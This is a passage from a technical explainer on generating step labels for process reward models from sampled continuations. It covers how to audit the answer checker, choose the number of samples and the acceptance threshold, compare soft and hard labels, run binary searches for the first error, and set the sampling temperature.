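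2. Draw a random sample of steps for which all k continuations failed, with some from each reason for rejection. The reason is often informative. When Wang and colleagues' checker reported that it could not parse an answer, the rules or the reference were at fault in 21 of 22 cases.

3. Read the end of each continuation without looking at the checker's verdict, and write down the answer it gives. Then compare that answer with the reference. If most of the continuations agree on a different answer, solve the problem independently, because the reference may be wrong.

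4. If any continuation gave the right answer, record whether extraction, comparison or the reference caused the rejection. If none did, the checker was correct, and the fault lies in the step or in the completer's later reasoning.

5. Draw another sample from the steps that passed on exactly one match, and read the matching continuation. If it does not really give the reference answer, the checker made a false match. If it does, any remaining fault is in the reasoning, such as a lucky guess or a repaired mistake.

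Steps with a single match are the best place to look for independent false matches. With f = 0.01 and k = 8, a wrong step from which no continuation succeeds has a 7.5% chance of exactly one false match and a 0.3% chance of two or more. The sample should also include a few steps with higher soft scores, to catch false matches that recur across continuations.

The audit should include people who read the raw outputs. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 review problems that a model had failed in all 24 attempts, even though that model could solve each intermediate step separately. GPT-5.5 attributed 22% to 29% of these failures to grading or formatting for each of six models. But it flagged only 6 of the 20 problems where the researchers had attributed the failure to the checker.

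The researchers' own judgement was also unreliable before they reread the outputs. They had classified 18 problems as genuine failures to combine known steps. They then gave these problems, along with all the intermediate answers, to Qwen3-8B, a different model from the one they had originally tested, and graded its responses by hand. It solved 16 of the 18 at least once in eight attempts. Fourteen of the 18 had an issue with the reference answer or the answer format.

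Each sample gives an estimate of how often the checker is at fault, weighted by how common each reason for rejection is in the full data. If 100 randomly chosen steps contain no checker errors, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. After repairing the checker or the reference answers, one can rerun the checker on the saved continuations, which takes far less compute than sampling new ones. Steps rejected by mistake will now pass, so labelling has to resume from those steps, with new continuations for the steps that follow.

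## Choosing the number of samples and the acceptance threshold

Every extra continuation gives both correct and wrong steps another chance to pass. The best number of samples depends on the gap between the success rates p and q and on how common wrong steps are. Math-Shepherd used 8 continuations per step, while MiPS used 8 on MATH but 32 on GSM8K and on programming problems.

### Where the two errors balance

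Suppose for now that all correct steps share one success rate p and all wrong steps share one success rate q. The false rejection rate is then (1 − p)ᵏ and the false acceptance rate is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. With p = 0.1 and q = 0.01, the two rates move as follows:

| k | False rejections | False acceptances | Sum | Wrong labels if 90% of steps are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1% | 91% | 81% |
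| 8 | 43% | 7.7% | 51% | 40% |
| 25 | 7.2% | 22% | 29% | 8.7% |
| 48 | 0.6% | 38% | 39% | 4.4% |
| 64 | 0.1% | 47% | 48% | 4.9% |

The sum of the false-rejection and false-acceptance rates is smallest near k = 25. The gap between the share of correct steps accepted and the share of wrong steps accepted equals one minus this sum, so a k near 25 separates the two groups best. If correct steps are nine times as common as wrong ones, false rejections have more effect on the overall share of steps mislabeled, which is smallest near k = 48. With this mix, the rule mislabels 40% of steps at k = 8, whereas accepting every step without sampling would mislabel only 10%.

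The general expression follows from asking what one more continuation changes. Let w be the number of correct steps for each wrong one, with w = 1 for the plain sum. Going from k to k + 1 continuations rescues a share p(1 − p)ᵏ of the correct steps and lets through a share q(1 − q)ᵏ of the wrong ones. The extra continuation reduces the total error as long as

w · p(1 − p)ᵏ > q(1 − q)ᵏ

which, for p above q, is the same as

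k < ln(wp/q) / ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The best k is the right-hand side rounded up, or 1 if that side is below 1. For p = 0.1 and q = 0.01, the right-hand side is 24.2 when w = 1, so the best k is 25. When w = 9, it is 47.2, so the best k is 48.

A stronger completer needs far fewer samples. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.3, the sum of the two error rates is lowest at k = 1. If the rates are weighted for correct steps being nine times as common as incorrect ones, the best k is 2, so the usual eight samples are far too many in either case.

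In real data p and q vary from step to step, and a single best k may not exist. Suppose that half of the correct steps have p = 0.5 and half have p = 0.01, while half of the wrong steps have q = 0 and half have q = 0.1. The sum of the error rates is 68% at k = 3 and rises to 85% at k = 25, which was the best choice in the uniform example and is the worst here. The sum then falls slowly towards 50% as k grows into the hundreds. It rises between k = 3 and k = 25 because the extra continuations mostly cause wrong steps with q = 0.1 to be accepted. Nearly all of those steps have been accepted by then, so further continuations mostly add correct steps with p = 0.01. Putting the average rates of 0.255 and 0.05 into the formula gives k = 7 and a predicted sum of 43%, but the actual sum at k = 7 is 73%.

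A better way to choose k is to measure the error rates on steps that people have already labelled. One can draw, say, 64 continuations from each of a few hundred such steps and count the successes, c, for each step. The pass@k formula, 1 − C(64 − c, k)/C(64, k), then gives the chance that k of the 64 continuations, chosen at random, include at least one success. Averaging this chance over the wrong steps gives the rate of false acceptances, and one minus its average over the correct steps gives the rate of false rejections. Both rates can be calculated for every k up to 64, with no assumption about how p and q are distributed.

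### The Math-Shepherd audit

In a small check of this kind, Wang and colleagues labelled 160 steps by hand, all from solutions to GSM8K training problems, and compared these labels with any-of-k labels from Llama 2 completers of three sizes, for k between 1 and 256. With the 70-billion-parameter completer, 86% of the any-of-k labels were right at k = 4. Accuracy fell at higher k, which they attribute to false acceptances. The formula predicts this for easy problems. If the completer usually succeeds from a correct step, few false rejections remain at k = 4, so further continuations mainly add false acceptances.

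The audit is too small to determine the best k. An accuracy of 86% on 160 steps has a margin of error of about five percentage points, and one point is fewer than two steps. Comparing different values of k on the same steps is somewhat more precise, but a decline of a few points still depends on a handful of labels. Accuracy alone also doesn't show how many of the wrong steps the rule caught.

The completers also had an advantage because their training data included the audited problems. When Wang and colleagues removed those problems, the labels matched the human ones much less closely. They concluded that a completer's training data should include the questions. That would raise p, but a completer that has memorized an answer can also reach it after a wrong step. The 86% therefore applies to problems that were in the training data. It also comes from a different set-up than the released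 Math-Shepherd labels, which a 7-billion-parameter completer produced with k = 8.

The completers date from 2023. Current reasoning models recover from errors much more often, so the decline would probably start at a smaller k with them.

The Math-Shepherd paper states in its limitations section that label quality rises with k. This fits the soft scores, which moved steadily closer to the human labels as k increased, but not the any-of-k labels.

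### Requiring more than one match

Large samples are more useful if the rule requires more matches. With p = 0.1, q = 0.01 and k = 64, requiring only one match rejects 0.1% of correct steps and accepts 47% of wrong ones. Requiring three matches raises the first rate to 3.9% but lowers the second to 2.7%.

The best threshold comes from comparing likelihoods. A result of c matches in k continuations is more probable after a correct step than after a wrong one if

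pᶜ(1 − p)ᵏ⁻ᶜ > qᶜ(1 − q)ᵏ⁻ᶜ

Taking logarithms turns this into a minimum share of matches:

c/k > ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) / ln(p(1 − q)/(q(1 − p)))

For p = 0.1 and q = 0.01, the minimum share is about 0.04, or one match in 25. Accepting on any match is therefore the best rule up to k = 25, and requiring a second match is better beyond that. For the strong completer, with p = 0.9 and q = 0.3, the minimum share is 0.64, which means at least six matches out of eight. This threshold rejects 3.8% of correct steps and accepts 1.1% of wrong ones, while the any-of-8 rule accepts 94% of wrong steps.

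Despite this apparent advantage, stricter thresholds produced worse process reward models in experiments by Zhang and colleagues. They labelled three million training samples with eight continuations per step and raised the share of matches needed for a positive label from 1/8 to 7/8. As the threshold rose, the models got worse both at choosing among eight solutions and at finding the first error in ProcessBench. Zhang and colleagues recommend accepting a step if any continuation matches.

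*Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* reports the same pattern for problems that include images. Its training set, VisualPRM400K, has 16 continuations for each of 3.2 million steps. When the threshold rose from one match to two and then three, one model's F1 score for classifying human-labelled steps fell from 65.1 to 64.3 and then 63.0. Another model's score fell from 65.6 to 65.3 and then 62.7.

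Differences between steps probably explain much of the conflict with the calculation above. The next table uses k = 8 and two kinds of correct step.

| Matches required | Correct steps with p = 0.5 rejected | Correct steps with p = 0.1 rejected | Wrong steps with q = 0.05 accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 43% | 34% |
| 2 | 3.5% | 81% | 5.7% |
| 3 | 14% | 96% | 0.6% |

Requiring a second match removes most false acceptances and adds few false rejections on easy steps, but it nearly doubles the already high false rejection rate on hard ones. Correct steps also far outnumber wrong ones in most training data, so even a small rise in the false rejection rate can add more bad labels than the stricter threshold removes. In VisualPRM400K, for example, the any-of-16 rule marks only 3.6% of steps as wrong. Where labelling stops at the first rejection, as it did for Zhang and colleagues, each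 additional rejection also discards the steps that follow.

These experiments evaluate models trained on the labels but do not compare the labels themselves with human judgements, so they do not show whether a stricter threshold makes individual labels more accurate.

### Positive labels that rest on few matches

*Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* treats positive labels with more matches as more reliable. It calls a positive label unreliable if the step's success rate is below a chosen level. Assuming that success rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, it proves that the probability of an unreliable label falls with every additional match. For example, if all success rates are equally likely beforehand and the chosen level is 0.1, a positive label based on one match in 16 continuations has a 52% chance of being unreliable,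 compared with 2% for four matches.

"Unreliable" here means that a step has a low success rate, not that it is wrong. A correct step on a hard problem would count as unreliable, while an error that the completer repairs every time would not. According to the paper, a higher threshold did harm because steps with few matches include both hard correct steps and steps that passed by accident.

The paper's remedy is to leave the labels alone and choose which solutions to train on. If r is the share of a solution's steps that have a positive label, and R is the average soft score of those steps, the solution gets the score

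(r(1 − r) + 0.05) · R

A solution with four accepted steps averaging 0.8 and one rejected step scores (0.16 + 0.05) × 0.8 = 0.168. A solution with five accepted steps averaging 0.9 scores 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045, because it has no rejected steps to contrast with the accepted ones. Training on the top tenth of solutions gave one model an F1 of 65.5, compared with 65.1 when it trained on all the data. The other model needed the top quarter to match its full-data result.

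Selecting for reliable positives alone did not work. Training on the quarter of solutions with the highest R gave an F1 of 62.8, below the 63.4 from a random quarter. Solutions in which every accepted step has a high soft score come largely from easy problems, and a model apparently learns little from them about recognising errors.

### Keeping the share of matches

The soft score needs no threshold because it uses the share of matching continuations as the training target, but it is a noisy estimate when k is small. Its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)/k), which is 0.18 for p = 0.5 and k = 8. Halving that takes four times as many continuations.

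Direct comparisons of models trained on hard labels and on soft scores disagree:

| Study | k | What the test measured | Hard labels | Soft scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 8 | Finding the first error (F1) | 40.2 | 40.2 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 8 | Choosing among 8 solutions (% right) | 65.5 | 64.4 |
| Luo and colleagues | 8 | Judging single steps (% right) | 63.3 | 70.1 |
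| Wang and colleagues (MiPS) | 8 | Choosing among GSM8K solutions (% right) | 79.2 | 80.3 |
| *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* | 16 | Judging single steps (F1) | 65.1 | 61.5 |

Zhang and colleagues suspect that label noise hid the difference between hard and soft labels in their data. After they removed the solutions for which a direct judge and the continuations gave different error locations, hard labels did clearly better in both tests. They argue that correctness is binary, so giving many fully correct steps a target below 1 makes the distinction a model should learn less clear. Luo and colleagues found a large advantage for soft scores, but they used a small test set and do not explain how they labelled its steps. If those labels also came from continuations, the test would partly measure how well a model predicts success.

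The MiPS result depends on how a model's step scores are combined into one score for a solution. Wang and colleagues trained three pairs of 7-billion-parameter models on GSM8K and scored each solution by either its highest or its lowest step score.

| Training target and solution score | Llemma | Llemma, further trained on mathematics | Mistral, further trained on mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, highest step | 54.7% | 72.4% | 80.3% |
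| Soft, lowest step | 51.2% | 70.1% | 77.8% |
| Hard, highest step | 50.2% | 68.9% | 78.1% |
| Hard, lowest step | 52.4% | 70.8% | 79.2% |

Soft scores worked better when the highest-scoring step determined a solution's score, and hard labels worked better when the lowest did. Wang and colleagues attribute this to errors in opposite directions. An imperfect completer makes soft scores too low, which harms methods that use the lowest score, while the any-of-k rule makes hard labels too high, which harms methods that use the highest.

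For example, suppose the steps of a correct solution have soft scores of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and those of a faulty one have 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The hard labels are then 1, 1, 1 and 1, 1, 0. With hard labels, both solutions have a highest score of 1, so only the lowest score distinguishes them. With soft scores, the highest scores differ by 0.5 and the lowest by only 0.25, because only a quarter of the completions from the correct solution's first step reached the correct answer.

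The best soft combination beat the best hard one by 1.1 to 2.3 percentage points. This result is about choosing solutions with right answers, so it does not show that soft scores are better for locating mistakes. Taking the highest step score would be useless for locating mistakes.

### Dividing by the success rate without the step

A soft score of 0.3 is a good sign on a problem the completer solves 20% of the time and a bad sign on one it solves 90% of the time, but a fixed threshold treats both the same. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (Sun, Du and colleagues, 2025) corrects for this by dividing the success rate after a step by the completer's success rate from the problem alone. Its method, EpicPRM, accepts the step if the ratio is above 0.5.

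Suppose a correct step on a hard problem lowers the success rate from 0.2 to 0.15, and a wrong step on an easy problem lowers it from 0.9 to 0.3. The ratios of the new rate to the old are 0.75 and 0.33, so EpicPRM accepts the correct step and rejects the wrong one. A fixed threshold of 0.25 would misjudge both. Ding and colleagues apply the same principle in SCAN, dividing soft scores by the completer's self-confidence.

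To choose the threshold, Sun and colleagues computed the ratio for 1,000 human-labelled steps from PRM800K. Some wrong steps had a ratio above zero, so the any-of-k rule would have accepted them. Correct steps became more common as the ratio rose, and human experts chose 0.5 after checking samples. Sun and colleagues report that any threshold between 0 and 1 separated the two groups better than zero did. Zhang and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about raising a threshold, but they used the same absolute threshold on every problem and measured trained models instead of agreement with human labels.

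EpicPRM also replaces the simple count of successes with a weighted one. Each continuation's weight is the logarithm of its perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under the completer. Sun and colleagues intend the weights to reduce the effect of chance in small samples, but their definition gives less probable continuations more weight. If one continuation succeeds with a weight of 0.2 and another fails with a weight of 0.6, the weighted success rate is 0.25 instead of 0.5. Random sampling already draws probable continuations more often, so the unweighted success rate is an unbiased estimate, and it is unclear what the weights add.

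Sun and colleagues labelled 50,000 steps this way, averaging the results of two completers. A small process reward model trained on these steps scored an average F1 of 35.5 on ProcessBench. The same base model scored 26.6 when trained on the much larger Math-Shepherd data and 41.1 when trained on the human labels of PRM800K. The new labels are evidently more useful per step than Math-Shepherd's, but the datasets also differ in their problems, solutions and completers, so the ratio alone may not explain the difference.

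Rescaling makes the label reflect a step's usefulness more and its correctness less. In the polynomial problem, multiplying out the brackets was a correct step, but it lowered a weak completer's success rate from 0.9 to 0.1, a ratio of 0.11. EpicPRM would almost always reject this step, while the any-of-8 rule would accept it 57% of the time. Both rules would accept the unsupported step "r = 4".

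Luo and colleagues take a blunter approach. To limit both kinds of error, they sample 32 solutions to each problem and drop the problem if none or all are right. This removes only the easiest and hardest problems for the completer. A problem that it solves 90% of the time has about a 3% chance of being dropped, so most problems on which a completer easily repairs mistakes stay in the data.

### Modelling the number of matches

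A trained model can also learn how certain a soft score is. In *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) train a process reward model, BetaPRM, to output a predicted success rate μ and a concentration κ for each step. The concentration is high when the success rate is probably close to μ. Together, μ and κ define a beta distribution with standard deviation √(μ(1 − μ)/(κ + 1)). For μ = 0.8, the standard deviation is 0.2 if κ = 3 and 0.04 if κ = 99.

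Training rewards the model for giving a high probability to the number of matches the completer produced. If a step had 4 matches in 16, a confident prediction near 0.25 scores well, a confident prediction near 0.8 scores very badly, and a less confident prediction scores in between. A further penalty discourages high concentration where μ differs from the observed share.

The usual loss for a soft score, −(c/k) ln μ − (1 − c/k) ln(1 − μ), already accounts for sampling noise in the target, because it equals the negative log-likelihood of c matches in k independent trials, divided by k and apart from a constant. Li and colleagues are therefore only partly right to object that ordinary training on soft scores treats the observed share as exact. The beta distribution also lets the model represent the uncertainty in its estimate of the success rate.

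That addition helped BetaPRM choose solutions. On four benchmarks of problems with images, it picked the right answer from 16 candidates more often than a model trained on soft scores. The average gain ranged from 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points across four base models. Part of the gain may come from how BetaPRM chooses, since it subtracts a penalty for each uncertain step, while the comparison model averages its scores.

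Error detection hardly changed. F1 on the human-labelled steps stayed the same for one base model, rose by about one point for two and fell by half a point for the fourth. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, which shares several authors with the BetaPRM paper, tested two of the same base models on the same benchmark with any-of-16 labels. With this simpler rule, the two models scored 65.1 and 65.6, higher than the 61.0 and 62.9 they scored with BetaPRM, which models the full counts.

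The concentration also does not measure whether a step is correct. If a step is wrong but the completer repairs the error in all 16 continuations, the best prediction is still a high success rate with high confidence.

### Stopping early and searching for the first error

Sampling continuations one at a time and stopping at the first match gives the same any-of-k labels as sampling all k, and it takes (1 − (1 − p)ᵏ)/p continuations on average. At k = 8 that is 1.1 for p = 0.9, 2.0 for p = 0.5 and 5.7 for p = 0.1. Only steps whose first seven continuations all fail use all eight. Stopping early gives up the soft score and adds some waiting time, because hardware can usually generate eight continuations in parallel.

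The binary search described earlier reduces the number of tests rather than the number of samples per test. OmegaPRM, the method by Luo and colleagues, aims to divide each solution into 16 pieces by length, regardless of where sentences or lines end. Suppose a solution has 16 steps, a wrong final answer and its first error at step 11. The search first tests the prefix ending at step 8, which passes, and then those ending at step 12 (fails), step 10 (passes) and step 11 (fails). These four tests identify step 11 as the first error.

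The four tests take 32 continuations, while testing all 16 steps takes 128. Testing in order and stopping at the first failure would take 88 here.

Now suppose that the first test is a false rejection, so all eight continuations from step 8 fail although the first eight steps are correct. The search moves to steps 1 to 8 and tests the prefixes ending at steps 4, 6 and 7. All three correctly pass, so the search labels step 8 as the first error. These later tests cannot correct the mistake because the search never returns to the second half. The training data then contain a correct step labelled as wrong and no label for step 11.

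Testing in order would make the same mistake if it falsely rejected step 8, and it has more chances to reject a correct prefix because it tests ten of them before it reaches the error, while the binary search tests two. If each test of a correct prefix has a 5% chance of a false rejection, independently of the others, testing in order stops too early 40% of the time, and the binary search rejects a correct prefix 10% of the time. But the binary search must also reject two faulty prefixes, ending at steps 12 and 11, while testing in order must reject only one. With a false acceptance rate of 34% per test, both methods find the right step about 40% of the time.

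The binary search suits a completer that rarely repairs mistakes, because a false acceptance does more harm than it does when testing in order. Wrongly accepting the prefix at step 12, for example, sends the search to steps 13 to 16, well past the error. Starting in the middle also has the advantage of skipping most of the early prefixes, where false rejection is most likely.

OmegaPRM avoids further work by storing and reusing its continuations. If a prefix has produced both successes and failures, a failed continuation usually contains an error of its own, so the method can search it next. It prefers failures from prefixes with high soft scores because the completer should have avoided those mistakes. With the same computing budget, Luo and colleagues obtained 15 million labels this way and 200,000 by testing every step, a 75-fold difference. Binary search reduces the work by at most a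 factor of four for a 16-step solution, so most of the gain must come from reusing continuations.

### Adapting the number of samples

Sun and colleagues measured how much of the saving comes from the search and how much from varying k. They located the first error in 800 faulty solutions, which in their data average about ten steps, in three ways:

| Method | Tests | Continuations | Tokens generated |
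|---|---|---|---|
| Every step in order, fixed k | 4,204 | 209,810 | 76.7 million |
| Binary search, fixed k | 2,620 | 133,780 | 42.5 million |
| EpicPRM's adaptive search | 2,539 | 70,400 | 27.3 million |

EpicPRM's adaptive binary search generated 64% fewer tokens than testing steps in order and 36% fewer than the plain binary search. The two binary searches run nearly the same number of tests, so the further reduction comes from using fewer continuations per test. The other two methods used 48 continuations per test, whereas EpicPRM starts with 16 and adds more until at least ten have succeeded or the total reaches 72. It needs about 20 for a problem that the completer solves half the time, and reaches the limit for one that the completer solves a tenth of the time.

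EpicPRM also adjusts which step it tests first to the difficulty of the problem. In 22,000 faulty solutions, Sun and colleagues found that first errors came earlier on harder problems, so the search starts about a quarter of the way through the solution if the completer rarely solves the problem, and about three quarters of the way through if it usually does. However, false rejections are most common early in solutions to hard problems. If the error positions came from sampled continuations, they would show the same pattern even if the true errors were spread evenly. The adjustment saved only 3% of the tests, which Sun and colleagues attribute to the solutions being short.

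Ma, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *From Static to Dynamic*, vary the number of samples from step to step. Their method, AMCS, starts with six continuations and sorts them into three groups by length and by the probability the completer assigned them. It then keeps sampling to refine the estimate for the group whose success rate is most uncertain, until the estimates are precise enough or the total reaches 32. Each new continuation joins the group it most resembles.

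The grouping affects only when sampling stops, not the estimate itself. AMCS weights each group's success rate by the group's share of the samples. If group j has sⱼ successes in nⱼ continuations and n is the total number of continuations, the estimate is Σ (nⱼ/n)(sⱼ/nⱼ) = Σ sⱼ/n, which is the ordinary soft score.

Stopping early is riskier after failures than after successes. One success determines an any-of-k label, but six failures do not, since a correct step with p = 0.1 fails six times in a row 53% of the time. A stopping rule based on the usual standard error √(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the observed share of successes, would stop after six failures because s = 0 makes the error zero. For any-of-k labels, samples saved by stopping after a success should go to steps that have not yet had one.

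### Getting more from the same samples

Continuations from neighbouring steps can also reduce the noise in a soft score. If the completer wrote the solution, as in MiPS, the next step is a random draw from the steps it might have written. The success rate after step t is then the average of the success rates after all possible next steps. The soft score after step t + 1 is therefore an unbiased, though noisier, estimate of the success rate after step t. A weighted average of the soft scores after steps t and t + 1 is less noisy than either score.

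For example, suppose that the success rate after step t is 0.5 and that the next step changes it to either 0.25 or 0.75, with equal probability. With eight continuations at each step, the soft score after step t has a variance of 0.031. The soft score after the next step also estimates the success rate after step t, with a variance of 0.086. Averaging the two scores, with a weight of 27% on the second, lowers the variance to 0.023 without any extra sampling. Using the first score alone, it would take about three more continuations to lower the variance as much.

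The averaging is unbiased only if the solutions are a random sample, but many pipelines deliberately select solutions with wrong answers, and the later steps of those solutions have lower success rates than usual. Averaging also makes it harder to locate the first error, which is what step labels are for. If step t is correct and step t + 1 contains the first error, mixing in the later score lowers the score of step t.

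## Choosing the temperature

The success rates p and q depend partly on the sampling temperature, which controls how often a completer departs from its most likely next token. A higher temperature can help the completer find a solution it would otherwise miss, but it also causes more mistakes. It can raise the success rate after wrong steps as well as correct ones, so temperature affects both false acceptances and false rejections.

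### From scores to probabilities

At each point in a text, a language model computes a score zᵢ, called a logit, for every token that could come next. Temperature sampling divides these scores by the temperature T and converts them into probabilities with the softmax function:

P(token i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Take three possible tokens, A, B and C, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1 the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so A has a probability of 7.39/11.11, or 66.5%. Other temperatures give:

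| Temperature | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |

The formula does not work at T = 0 because it would divide by zero, but as T approaches 0 the probability of the top token approaches 1. By convention, T = 0 means always taking the top token. All k continuations from a prefix are then identical, so the any-of-k label is the same as with k = 1 and the soft score can only be 0 or 1. This is why Wu and colleagues generated only one solution per question at T = 0, but 1,024 at every other temperature. In practice, small numerical differences between runs can make the continuations diverge, but they are not a reliable source of variety.

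The same temperature can affect two completers very differently. If another model gives A, B and C scores of 4, 2 and 0, its probabilities at T = 2 equal the first model's at T = 1. A temperature that worked in a paper with one completer may therefore be a poor choice for another.

### Independent samples from one prefix

Once the prefix is fixed, the k continuations are independent draws from the same distribution at any positive temperature. The rule therefore accepts a correct step with probability

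1 − (1 − p(T))ᵏ

where p(T) is the success rate at temperature T. A common explanation for using a higher temperature is that it makes the samples more diverse. But for a single prefix, diversity has no effect beyond its effect on p(T), since eight different failures lead to a rejection just as eight identical ones do. It also follows that the temperature with the highest p(T) is the best one for accepting that step at every k.

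The best temperature can still depend on k when there are many prefixes, because each has its own p(T). Consider an easy prefix and a hard one:

| Prefix | p at the lower temperature | p at the higher temperature | Accepted at k = 32, lower temperature | Accepted at k = 32, higher temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.9 | 0.6 | above 99.99% | above 99.99% |
| Hard | 0.002 | 0.05 | 6% | 81% |

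With one sample per prefix, the lower temperature is better, averaging a 45% success rate against 33% for the higher one. With 32 samples, the higher temperature's loss on the easy prefix no longer matters, and its gain on the hard prefix is large. In this example, the higher temperature accepts more correct steps from k = 3 onward.

The three tokens can also show why p(T) might rise and then fall. Suppose only C begins a method the completer can finish. After C, the completer has to pick the right token at 20 more points, each with a single wrong token whose score is 5 lower.

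| Temperature | Chance of picking C | Chance of 20 right tokens after that | p(T) | Accepted at k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 99.9% | 1.6% | 12% |
| 1 | 9.0% | 87% | 7.9% | 48% |
| 2 | 18.6% | 21% | 3.8% | 27% |

A higher temperature helps at the one point where the completer's most likely token is wrong and hurts at the 20 points where it is right. If A began the right method instead, the most likely token would be right at every point, and p(T) would fall steadily from 100% at T = 0 to 87%, 58% and 10%. *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference* (2025) uses a similar simplification, treating each token as either proper or improper and assuming that a higher temperature raises the initial rate of improper tokens.

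### The effect on wrong steps

For a wrong step, the chance of acceptance is 1 − (1 − q(T))ᵏ. If a higher temperature raises q from 0.002 to 0.05, false acceptances at k = 32 rise from 6% to 81%, just as correct acceptances did for the hard prefix. This could happen because the completer more often abandons the reasoning in the prefix, recomputes a value or guesses an answer it would not normally give. But q can also fall, because repairing a mistake takes a coherent argument, which a high temperature can disrupt.

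Whether a higher temperature improves the labels depends on how much it raises p compared with q. In the next example, it raises p from 0.1 to 0.2 and q from 0.01 to 0.03.

| Temperature | k | False rejections | False acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 8 | 43% | 7.7% |
| Higher | 8 | 17% | 22% |
| Lower | 17 | 17% | 16% |

At k = 8, the two error rates add up to 38% at the higher temperature and 51% at the lower one. Taking 17 samples at the lower temperature gives the same false rejection rate as taking 8 at the higher temperature, with fewer false acceptances. The higher temperature therefore saves nine samples per step but gives slightly worse labels.

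When all correct steps share one p and all wrong steps share one q, the two error rates are linked by

false acceptance rate = 1 − (false rejection rate)ʳ, where r = ln(1 − q)/ln(1 − p)

For small success rates, r is close to q/p. If a higher temperature doubles both rates, r hardly changes, and the effect is about the same as doubling k. A new temperature improves the trade-off only if it lowers r. In the example, r rises from 0.095 to 0.137.

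### Experiments on whole problems

Most experiments on temperature start from the problem alone. They show how p(T) behaves with an empty prefix, but they cannot measure q(T) because they include no wrong step to continue from.

The oldest well-known result comes from Chen and colleagues, who tested Codex on 164 programming problems. For a model with 679 million parameters, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. They attribute the difference to samples being more diverse at higher temperatures. This also fits the example of the easy and hard prefixes, since pass@k is an average over problems of different difficulty. A version of Codex trained further on standalone functions did best at slightly higher temperatures whenever k was above 1, possibly because the extra training had narrowed its output distribution.

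The pattern has exceptions, even among models of that period. *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models of Code* (2022) found that a temperature of 0.8 lowered pass@100 for a code model with 2.7 billion parameters.

*Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving* (2025) looked at individual problems instead of averages. It sampled 64 solutions per problem from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct at temperatures from 0 to 1.2. As in the example, higher temperatures lowered the success rate on easy problems and slightly raised it on hard ones. But the gain on hard problems was evidently much smaller than a rise from 0.002 to 0.05. After reinforcement learning, temperature made little difference at any difficulty.

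Later results for a larger model also suggest that temperature has a small effect after reinforcement learning. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tested a trained version of Qwen3-4B on 120 AIME problems. Its pass@256 was 58.3% at a temperature of 0.4, 61.4% at 0.6 and 59.1% at 0.8. The largest difference is equivalent to fewer than four problems.

Wu and colleagues tested four Qwen3 models at temperatures from 0 to 1.2 in steps of 0.1. The average success rate and pass@k at small k were nearly the same at every temperature. Pass@k varied with temperature at large k, where it depends on problems that the model rarely solves. Each of these problems had its own best temperature, and higher temperatures were not consistently better.

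One example task was to count the zeros of sin(7π sin(5x)) for x between 0 and 2π. Solving it requires noticing that sin(5x) must be a multiple of 1/7 and then counting the cases. Qwen3-4B solved it in 2 of 1,024 attempts at T = 0.7 and in none at T = 0.9, where it typically guessed the number of zeros from approximate intersections. This is weak evidence of a real difference, because if both temperatures had the same success rate, two successes would both fall at T = 0.7 a quarter of the time.

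Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) made the most detailed measurements, in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* They tested four models on programming problems, mathematics problems, and multiple-choice questions about what characters in a story believe. They used 16 to 38 temperatures between 0.075 and 4.2, usually sampled each problem 1,500 times per temperature, and plotted the success rate against temperature. Nearly all of these temperature profiles had a single peak. The success rate either started at 1 for T = 0 and fell, or started at 0, rose and then fell. These are the two shapes in the three-token example. The success rate has to start at 0 or 1 because the model gives only one answer at T = 0.

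Orly and colleagues define a problem's hardness as H = −1/ln(1 − p), where p is the chance that one sample succeeds at the best temperature for that problem. H is the number of samples that gives a 63% chance of at least one success, about 9.5 for p = 0.1. They show that extra samples help most on problems with a hardness close to k, since much easier problems get solved anyway and much harder ones still fail. The effect stays above about a third of its maximum for H between k/3.15 and k/0.16. For k = 8, this range covers success rates from about 2% to 33%, so the choice of temperature matters mostly for steps with those success rates.

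### Mixing temperatures

The k continuations do not all have to use the same temperature. If continuation j uses temperature Tⱼ, the chance of acceptance is

1 − (1 − p(T₁)) · (1 − p(T₂)) · … · (1 − p(Tₖ))

For a single prefix, sampling every continuation at that prefix's best temperature works at least as well as any mixture of temperatures. Mixing can help only when the best temperature differs between prefixes and isn't known in advance.

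Wu and colleagues report that, across their models and five benchmarks, combining the samples from all temperatures solved 7.3 percentage points more problems than 1,024 samples at T = 0.6. But the combined set contained about twelve times as many samples, so for Qwen3-4B on the 30 AIME problems of 2025, they also drew 13,312 samples at T = 0.7. The combined samples still solved two more problems, a difference of 6.7 percentage points.

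The extra samples at T = 0.7 produced right answers to some new problems, but GPT-5's review of the reasoning found that these were only guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so even uniform random guessing would almost certainly produce the right answer within 13,312 attempts. The any-of-k rule would count such guesses as successes.

Orly and colleagues compared single temperatures with the best possible mixture for each k. The mixture did about 10% better than any fixed temperature for at least some values of k. When they instead chose the best single temperature for each k, most of the advantage disappeared.

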